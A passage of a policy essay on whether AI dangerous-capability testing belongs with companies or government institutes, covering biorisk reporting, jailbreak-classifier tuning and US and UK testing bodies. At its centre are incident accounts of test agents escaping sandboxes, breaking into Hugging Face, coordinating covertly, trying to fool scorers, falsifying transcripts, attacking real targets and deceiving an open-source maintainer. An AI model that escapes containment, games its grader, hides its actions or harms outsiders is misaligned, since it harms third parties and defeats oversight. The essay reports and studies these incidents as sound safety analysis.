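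In every field, the model sometimes gave instructions as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD, but Amazon confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. The company used the findings when deciding on safeguards and deployment. It could not have used a single verdict on the whole model to identify which field to worry about. A score for each field might have been enough, and there is no obvious reason a government couldn't send one.

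Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, are harder to interpret. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's tests, reports that people who used the model in a virology trial made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Users of the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, so errors did not fall steadily with each newer model. In another trial, experts found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model's help.

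The same model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 threshold, and 0.574 on the VCT, more than twice the expert average. Taken alone, these scores would suggest that the model is dangerous, whereas the trials with people might suggest less cause for concern. Anthropic has to weigh both kinds of evidence when it decides how strong its safeguards should be, and it has an interest in the answer, which is a good reason to want an outside verdict. But an outside body could interpret the evidence without running the tests, provided that it saw all of it.

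### Do the reports support their conclusions?

Outsiders who read the published reports often can't follow the reasoning. Ho and Berg (2025) published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* within weeks of the Opus 4 release. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain that many company reports include too little detail about how testers ran an evaluation, what they found and how they judged the danger from the results.

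The Claude 4 report has examples of the last problem. Anthropic set the expert average as the threshold on the VCT, and every Claude model in the comparison passed it, including Sonnet 4 and the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic still judged Sonnet 4 safe enough for ordinary safeguards because it thought the test had become too easy to be informative. It may well be right about the test, but a reader can't tell what score would have changed its decision.

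Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of Deloitte's 33 questions, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18. Anthropic says human grading made this test unreliable, so the low score is weak evidence of safety.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, find that trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have had too few participants, lacked necessary control conditions and used methods too different to compare. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as reassurance. In their view, a company claiming safety should have to show that any effect is smaller than a limit it fixed beforehand. By that standard, the Active Site trial was not reassuring about its main outcome either, though the researchers did not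 present it as proof of safety.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) write in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies define their safety thresholds differently and often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed one. They tried to work out a common minimum threshold for biology but concluded that the evidence was too limited. A public institute would face the same lack of evidence, so moving the tests there would not by itself produce a better threshold.

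The companies' main answer is that some details are dangerous to publish. Anthropic withholds certain results and thresholds from the public but says it gives its complete assessment to its outside testing partners. It also does not disclose which attacks worry it most, in case that encourages someone to try them. It concedes that written plans are a much weaker guide than real attempts, but says it adopted a similar threshold for them to be cautious. Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of publishing an outline of their method outweighed the remaining risk.

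This is a reasonable defence of leaving things out, but a weaker answer to the complaint that conclusions don't follow from results, because Anthropic could explain why passing the VCT had no consequences without revealing anything about biology.

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a reporting standard developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under STREAM, a report should state which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active and how they drew out the model's best performance. It should also state what result would have changed the company's conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed. When a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company should give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement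 from that body in the public report. According to Gupta and colleagues, no company report satisfied all the criteria.

STREAM covers the reporting of chemical and biology benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on trials with people. It rates the report rather than the test, so a company could rate well by thoroughly documenting a bad test. It does address much of the mistrust behind calls to confine testing to public institutions, while leaving the testing with companies. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a similar approach for trials with people, in which companies would file their methods in a secure government register before collecting data and independent reviewers would check them. Such a reviewer might have noticed that no model could reach Anthropic's upper threshold. Both schemes give the government another copy of sensitive material, though much less material than if all the testing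 were transferred to government.

### Tuning safeguards without the transcripts

Companies also elicit dangerous answers to build and repair their defences, and confining elicitation to public institutions would hinder them most in this work. To train the classifiers for Opus 4, Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable ones and generated artificial conversations of each type. It then had people attack the resulting defences. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that reliably get past both the model's own refusals and the classifiers. Outsiders could earn a reward for finding one.

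The attackers found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes. When it learns of a new jailbreak, the company generates many similar examples and retrains the classifier on them, aiming to finish within days or weeks. The released classifier also raises substantially fewer false alarms than the research version.

The argument is that a developer who can't test can't adjust its classifier properly. A classifier that is too lenient lets dangerous answers through, and one that is too strict blocks people doing ordinary medical research. Any change may affect both problems, and the developer can find out only by attacking the system again and checking it on innocent requests. Testers also have to read the answers to tell which jailbreaks are serious, because Anthropic found that some make the model much less capable, so a person who used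 one would get little real help.

Supporters of confinement counter that the developer should receive results but not transcripts. A public laboratory would attack the model and report which methods worked, how often, in which field, and whether the answers would have helped anyone. This could work rather well for universal jailbreaks, because they succeed on many questions and the laboratory could often demonstrate them with a harmless one. NNSA did something similar when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for nuclear conversations, which Anthropic used to build a working classifier.

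Withholding transcripts from the developer would work less well for borderline cases. If a laboratory reports only that the classifier missed 6% of dangerous biology questions, the developer doesn't know whether to move the classifier's boundary a little or redraw it, and guessing wrong would block legitimate scientists. The laboratory could send artificial examples near the boundary, but the more realistic they were, the more they would resemble the withheld transcripts.

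Another drawback of confining these tests to public institutions is delay. Anthropic and NNSA spent a year on testing before they began to build safeguards, whereas Anthropic aims to repair a biology classifier within weeks. METR says that new classifiers probably take months to develop, so companies should start before a trial shows that they need them. A public laboratory could help by sending companies scores early and often, including scores for models that pass.

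Anthropic's artificial training conversations include examples of prohibited requests and answers. A company that asks a model to write such examples is eliciting dangerous material, even if only to block it, and a strict government-only rule would forbid this. The rule would need an exemption for work on safeguards, and a company could plausibly describe much of its elicitation as safeguards work.

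## Cyber tests that reached real systems, at OpenAI and at a British government institute

Unlike a biology test, whose hazards lie mostly in the documents it leaves behind, a hacking test can do damage while it is running, because the tester gives an AI agent a computer and a target and tells it to attack. If the agent attacks the wrong target, people outside the test bear the consequences. In July 2026 this happened at OpenAI and then, less than three weeks later, at AISI. Both were running tests with safeguards off, and both tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two incidents allow a rough comparison between a company and a public body.

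### From a benchmark to Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the attacked system protects. OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that its products use to block hacking. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

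The agents ran in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments with no direct internet access. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download it through a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began to reach the public internet on 8 July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into the platform, using weaknesses in its systems and login details that its users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's data sets, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

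### What 1,200 agents were trying to do

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had worked out how to leave messages for one another on the shared server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of the assignments on this improvised message board while it was active.

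Many of these agents had tasks that no model has ever solved. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks remain unsolved after many attempts. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July, it said the models had been seeking test solutions in Hugging Face's database, but METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the tests' scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They had also concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They then spent most of their joint effort trying to fool the scorer or tamper with it.

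As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have cheated successfully without touching Hugging Face. The difference between the two accounts matters in practice because a tester who thinks the agents only wanted the answers would hide the answers better, which would not have removed the reason for this attack.

Agents also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Even so, anyone who inspects AI tests by reading logs, as a licensing authority would probably have to, should want those logs kept where the agents can't access them.

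Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. The earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair were out of scope. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

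In a footnote, METR admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings, and it deserves credit for the admission. But the main question for a public inquiry would have been why OpenAI didn't stop the agents sooner, and only OpenAI has answered that.

### Two months of warnings

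The first signs appeared in May, during training. An agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on the shared server asking other agents for it, and others began leaving notes too. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to get online. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. It continued until 4 July, when the agents' traffic knocked the server out. The next day investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet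 again the following day.

The monitoring worked, at least in June and July, but people did not act on it firmly enough. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. Nothing published so far shows that commercial pressure affected the decision on 27 June, although a company racing to finish a model has a reason to keep a test running. The staff on call may have thought the activity was harmless.

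Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that were taking over parts of its research infrastructure. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

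### Disclosure in instalments

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that one of its models had caused the Hugging Face breach, a day after making the connection. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that the company had disclosed a separate incident the day before, in which a pre-release model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests.

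Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven-bullet update that OpenAI published alongside it, and described heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to explain more. OpenAI later published a full technical report, which is long and fairly self-critical. Most of what outsiders know about the warnings in May and June comes from that report.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. A similar attack had forced OpenAI to shut down a server six days before data was taken from the first Hugging Face server, which makes it hard to call the later attack unforeseeable. OpenAI can reply that it had repaired the flaws it knew of and that the agents then found a new one. European regulators have also been asking about the incidents.

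### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests, disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and later found a fourth. In every case, an outside partner had built the test. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

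Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while its staff were gathering transcripts for an investigation by METR. The incident dated from January 2026, so it had gone unnoticed for seven months, far longer than either OpenAI or AISI took to notice a problem. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has also withdrawn its first explanation, that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence against this.

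### AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the ranges, 122 runs in all. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and had allowed access to the open internet to let agents download tools and to imitate a human attacker's conditions. No agent escaped from a sandbox, and those that went wrong used the internet access AISI had given them.

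Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs that went out of bounds | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to it, a gap at least this large, with Mythos 5 worse, would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The table describes this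 test well enough, but the fifth of runs in which Mythos 5 misbehaved isn't a reliable guide to how often it would do so elsewhere.

In that sustained effort, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of another piece of the code opened it only inside a secure environment. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

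AISI caught the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. Catching it was partly luck. The agent had turned to Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so an agent that never met those restrictions might have carried on unnoticed.

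AISI names several causes. The agents were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved when they had the right instructions. Nobody had told them not to use the internet against outsiders or deceive people. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

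Impossible tasks and a lack of explicit limits also contributed to the attack at OpenAI. In preliminary experiments afterward, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could drop by more than 99% when it replaced the sparse prompts it gives research models with the instructions and software from its coding product. If that result holds up, both testers had left out one of the easiest precautions available.

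### The repairs, and a study of Mythos 5

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and changed how it designs tests and test environments, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It had also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

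The pause lasted about two months, which was sensible for one institute while others kept working. If a government-only rule had made AISI the only body in Britain allowed to run such tests, the country would have had none during the pause, and ministers would have had to either hold back new models or allow their release untested. A second public laboratory would reduce this risk, but it would need its own experts and its own copies of the models.

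In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the model had behaved as it did. The researchers went back to the point in the worst run just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added facts to the progress summary the model was working from, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it what it thought of the plan.

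After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope, but even after 16 it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it held back in 22 of 25 samples. An explicit prohibition evidently helps a great deal, but it failed in the other three samples, which is too often for testers to rely on it.

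Five of the other six models in this experiment, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked after saying that attacking would cause harm, though this pattern was less consistent for some of them and depended on how the researchers asked the question. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Its good result may be partly misleading, because it mentioned more often in its reasoning that someone might be testing it, and a model that behaves well for that reason might behave worse when it thinks it isn't being tested.

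Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. One was that the maintainer kept a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and so must be an AI agent, but many human programmers keep such files. Such reasoning makes monitoring harder. When Anthropic used its own Mythos 5 incident to test a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor accepted the claim that everything was simulated and raised no alarm. The alerts that exposed the agents at OpenAI and AISI came from ordinary security tools, which record what a program does regardless of its reasons.

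### The company and the institute compared

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No direct internet; agents broke out through a shared server | Internet open by choice; no agent tried to leave the sandbox |
| Earlier warnings | Staff saw signs in May, alerts on 27 June and 5 July | None reported |
| From first action against outsiders to the alert that ended it | About nine days | About three days |
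| From that alert to public disclosure | Two days | Seven days |
| Outside review | METR, published on 26 August | METR, still receiving transcripts in late October |
| Harm | Break-in at Hugging Face; use of accounts on other services | None found |
| Legal consequence | California's lawsuit | None reported |

AISI did better on most rows. It noticed sooner, stopped everything at once and seems to have hurt nobody. OpenAI disclosed faster, although Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. OpenAI also had a finished outside review within six weeks.

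Much of AISI's advantage may have little to do with its being public. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, while AISI was running 122. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most about 6% of OpenAI's agents used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack, whereas 8.2% of AISI's runs went out of bounds. These rates are only loosely comparable because the two testers counted different things, but they are no evidence that AISI's agents were better behaved. OpenAI had far more agents, and they could pool their discoveries. AISI also did not test the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, which had been trained in persistence and teamwork.

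Agents in AISI's sandbox had an open internet connection, so they had little reason to break out. Nobody knows whether it would have contained the agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox.

AISI also had a warning that OpenAI lacked. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July and named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved. Four days later, AISI was running agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on hacking tasks with classifiers off and open internet access. That left little time to react, and AISI's runs may have been ready to start before the announcement. Still, a specialist public body with no product to launch read about the danger and did not cut off internet access in time.

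The argument for confinement depends on public institutions containing dangerous tests better than companies do, and AISI's experience makes that hard to assume. But it doesn't show that companies are safer. OpenAI let a test continue after its staff had seen agents misusing the server, and the damage was much worse than in AISI's case. Two cases are too few to rank the two kinds of institution. Adding Anthropic's incidents wouldn't help much, because the known incidents are only the failures that somebody found, and a tester that never searches its old transcripts will have none on record.

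All three testers have tightened control of what an agent can reach and adopted monitoring that can stop a test while it runs. AISI and Anthropic are also paying more attention to tasks that have no permitted solution. None of these remedies depends on who owns the laboratory, so an authority that licensed testers could require them of companies and public institutes alike. Such an authority could also have refused to let OpenAI restart on 7 July until someone outside the company had checked the repairs.

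### Who has reason to tell?

Supporters of public testing can reasonably reply that every tester will have accidents, so what a tester does afterwards matters more, and that a body that sells nothing has less to hide. AISI published its account of the causes, including its own misjudgement, with its first announcement. It let Anthropic's researchers study unredacted transcripts, then published unflattering findings about models from both companies. OpenAI released its account in stages over several weeks and kept the right to cut METR's report. It is also unclear when OpenAI would have discovered or disclosed the break-in if Hugging Face had not caught the intruders first.

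The contrast is real, but smaller than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents that no victim had yet made public, and Anthropic went looking for them. AISI has interests of its own, since it depends on companies for access to their models and for permission to switch off the classifiers. Its report calls this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", which gives the test rather too much credit, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill and a general network alarm detected the behaviour.

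AISI is also an unusually open public body. If the law reserved cyber elicitation to the state, much of the work might go to intelligence agencies, which would be unlikely to publish a frank account of their mistakes within a week. A private laboratory, after all, discovered Dugway's live anthrax. A tester's incentives to disclose probably depend more on its duties and on who may investigate it than on whether it belongs to the state.

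The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave. That would take weeks or months and much deeper access than METR had at OpenAI. A legislature could require both companies and public testers to grant this access and to report serious incidents by a deadline.

A country that confined this work to its own institutes would also have to decide beforehand who compensates the victims when an institute's agent breaks into a stranger's computer. Hugging Face can hold OpenAI to account as one company dealing with another, and California can take OpenAI to court. AISI's agents were acting on an American company's platform, against people who might have lived anywhere. If the malicious code had got through, victims abroad would have had to seek redress from the British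 government, which is usually harder than suing a company.

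## What the British and American government testers may do and can do

A government-only rule needs public bodies with a legal right to access the models, enough skilled people to test them, and a willingness to report results that their own ministers dislike. Britain and the United States each have a civilian testing institute and a much larger intelligence agency.

### AISI works by consent

AISI belongs to the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament created it or gave it the power to demand a model from a developer. Companies give its testers access voluntarily and decide whether to switch off their classifiers for them. Its staff are ordinary civil servants, so the Computer Misuse Act, which makes it a crime to enter a computer without permission, applies to them much as it does to a private tester. Unlike GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence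 agency, AISI can't get warrants to break into computers.

To confine elicitation to AISI, a British government would therefore have to legislate for both a power to obtain models and a ban on everyone else's tests.

In 2025 AISI reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. They test models' skill at hacking, biology and chemistry, the strength of companies' safeguards, and whether agents escape human control. The team is large for a government, but companies do more testing. Anthropic's search of its old cyber tests covered more than three times as many transcripts as AISI's search after the July incident. The two may count transcripts differently, but AISI would probably still have to grow several times larger to do the cyber testing of all the leading companies.

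### The hardest range

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a series of harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in the hardest simulation in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did so.

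Several conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. But the network had strong security controls and AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. Both did original security research to get through. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

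The set-up error matters less than the lack of defenders. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the extra access can't have been enough to win, because that model still failed every time. But a real company's security staff might notice an intruder during an attack that takes hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model was run 12 times. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of winning all 12 runs, so the true rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%.

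GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run, so a dozen runs cost roughly $2,000, which a public institute can easily afford. Building the range is the expensive part, and this one is already nearly too easy to be a useful measure. Two models with perfect scores can't be ranked on it, and a stronger successor could score no higher. In AISI's tests, models went from a first success on its weak network to repeated success on its hardest in about eight months. If AISI were the only permitted tester, a delay in building the next range would leave the country without a useful measurement.

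The best reason to want a public tester is that it can give every company the same test. AISI ran seven models on its ranges in July, but its published results for Zero Energy so far cover only OpenAI's models. It says it expects to test other developers' models later.

### CAISI, now officially CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that it would focus more on the potential of commercial AI and continue testing for safety and vulnerabilities.

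On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The change leaves existing legal definitions alone for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*. The order is very likely why the center's official NIST page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center did most of its known work under its old name, CAISI, which some journalists still use.

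NIST has assigned the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking and helping with biological or chemical weapons. The centre coordinates with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies, but leading classified testing is not part of its job.

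The same list of duties weakens the claim that a public tester has no commercial interests. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help to secure American dominance of international standards. Its staff don't profit when a model passes a test, but they work for a body with a duty to help the industry that makes the models. This is a conflict of interest, though a milder one than a company's.

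Anthropic and OpenAI were the first companies to agree to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since joined them, and that the centre renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. These five companies are a good share of American frontier developers, but any of them could presumably decline to renew its agreement.

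The centre has had far less money than its British counterpart. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and it still had no permanent head in November.

That month an Associated Press story, carried by several outlets, raised two further concerns. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls the centre "tiny" and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), says, citing unnamed sources, that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither point is official, and the two versions don't confirm each other because they come from the same reporting.

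The claim about publishing is partly wrong. NIST lists several of the centre's publications from the second half of 2026, including a draft guide to measuring uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027, and assessments of three Chinese models released that summer, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In 2024 the centre's predecessor and AISI had published joint pre-release tests of American models. So the centre still publishes, but it seems to have stopped publishing about the models most Americans use, on which the public would most want an impartial opinion.

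CAISI also relies on private organisations for some of its tests. In October, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with the centre. Meta, which trains its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A strict government-only rule would end this kind of help or force the centre to hire the people who provide it.

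### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave the leading role in testing for hacking ability to the NSA rather than to CAISI. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following procedure:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and the federal civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, create a classified benchmark of AI hacking skill and a threshold for concern. NIST is among the bodies they consult.
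2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
4. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The access comes with rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property.
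5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. BGR also notes that the final version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted.

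None of this confines elicitation to public institutions. Companies may still test as they like, and the government adds its own test for those that volunteer. The procedure also covers only hacking, so a model with alarming virology capabilities but modest cyber skills would not be a covered frontier model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps in the order. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

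A presidential memorandum that followed on 5 June instead directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director to work with companies on protecting data centres and advanced AI. If company security is the main worry, this seems a better remedy than moving the tests, because the companies will hold the original weights wherever the tests are run.

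A White House official said the framework was finished by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but little else about it is public. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In November, The Information reported that the administration would not disclose more (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders can't tell how many models have crossed the threshold or whether it is sensible.

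The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI developers for money because their outside work is restricted. The government would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

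The research centres would be well placed to catch technical mistakes, but less able to resist the government, because the Defense Department sponsors them and would choose them as assessors. Still, it would help to have a second set of experts who can tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong.

### Two models withdrawn

The American government has stronger powers than the voluntary framework suggests. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

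The Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, confirmed the core of the episode on 9 July. It wrote that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, though it mentioned one model rather than two.

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before certain technology goes abroad or, in many cases, before a foreign national uses it inside the United States. People all over the world use the same online model, and a company can't easily check every customer's nationality. This is probably why an export rule could also take a product away from Americans.

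The June order doesn't prevent such action. It bars officials from reading "this section" as authority for compulsory licensing, but doesn't affect any powers they have under other laws. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. That seems a fair description of the effect on Anthropic, although a real licensing system would normally have published conditions and a way to appeal.

The government's action was the wrong tool for controlling elicitation, though. It stopped customers from using the models, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it stopped Anthropic's own staff from testing them, and the company still held the weights. The episode may also affect which developers volunteer under the new framework. A developer might hold back because handing over a model early could give the government evidence for withdrawing it, or it might decide that cooperating is safer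 because the government can act anyway. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at the effect on companies' compliance.

The government's own testers can lose access too. On 23 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that some NSA staff could no longer use Mythos 5, one of the most capable hacking models in existence, because of a supply-chain dispute involving Anthropic. The agency was then three weeks into its 60-day timetable for deciding how to test such models.

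### Reviews that nobody announced

The NSA may already be doing more than the order describes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 6 December 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. According to the article, the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and it isn't clear why the administration keeps the practice quiet.

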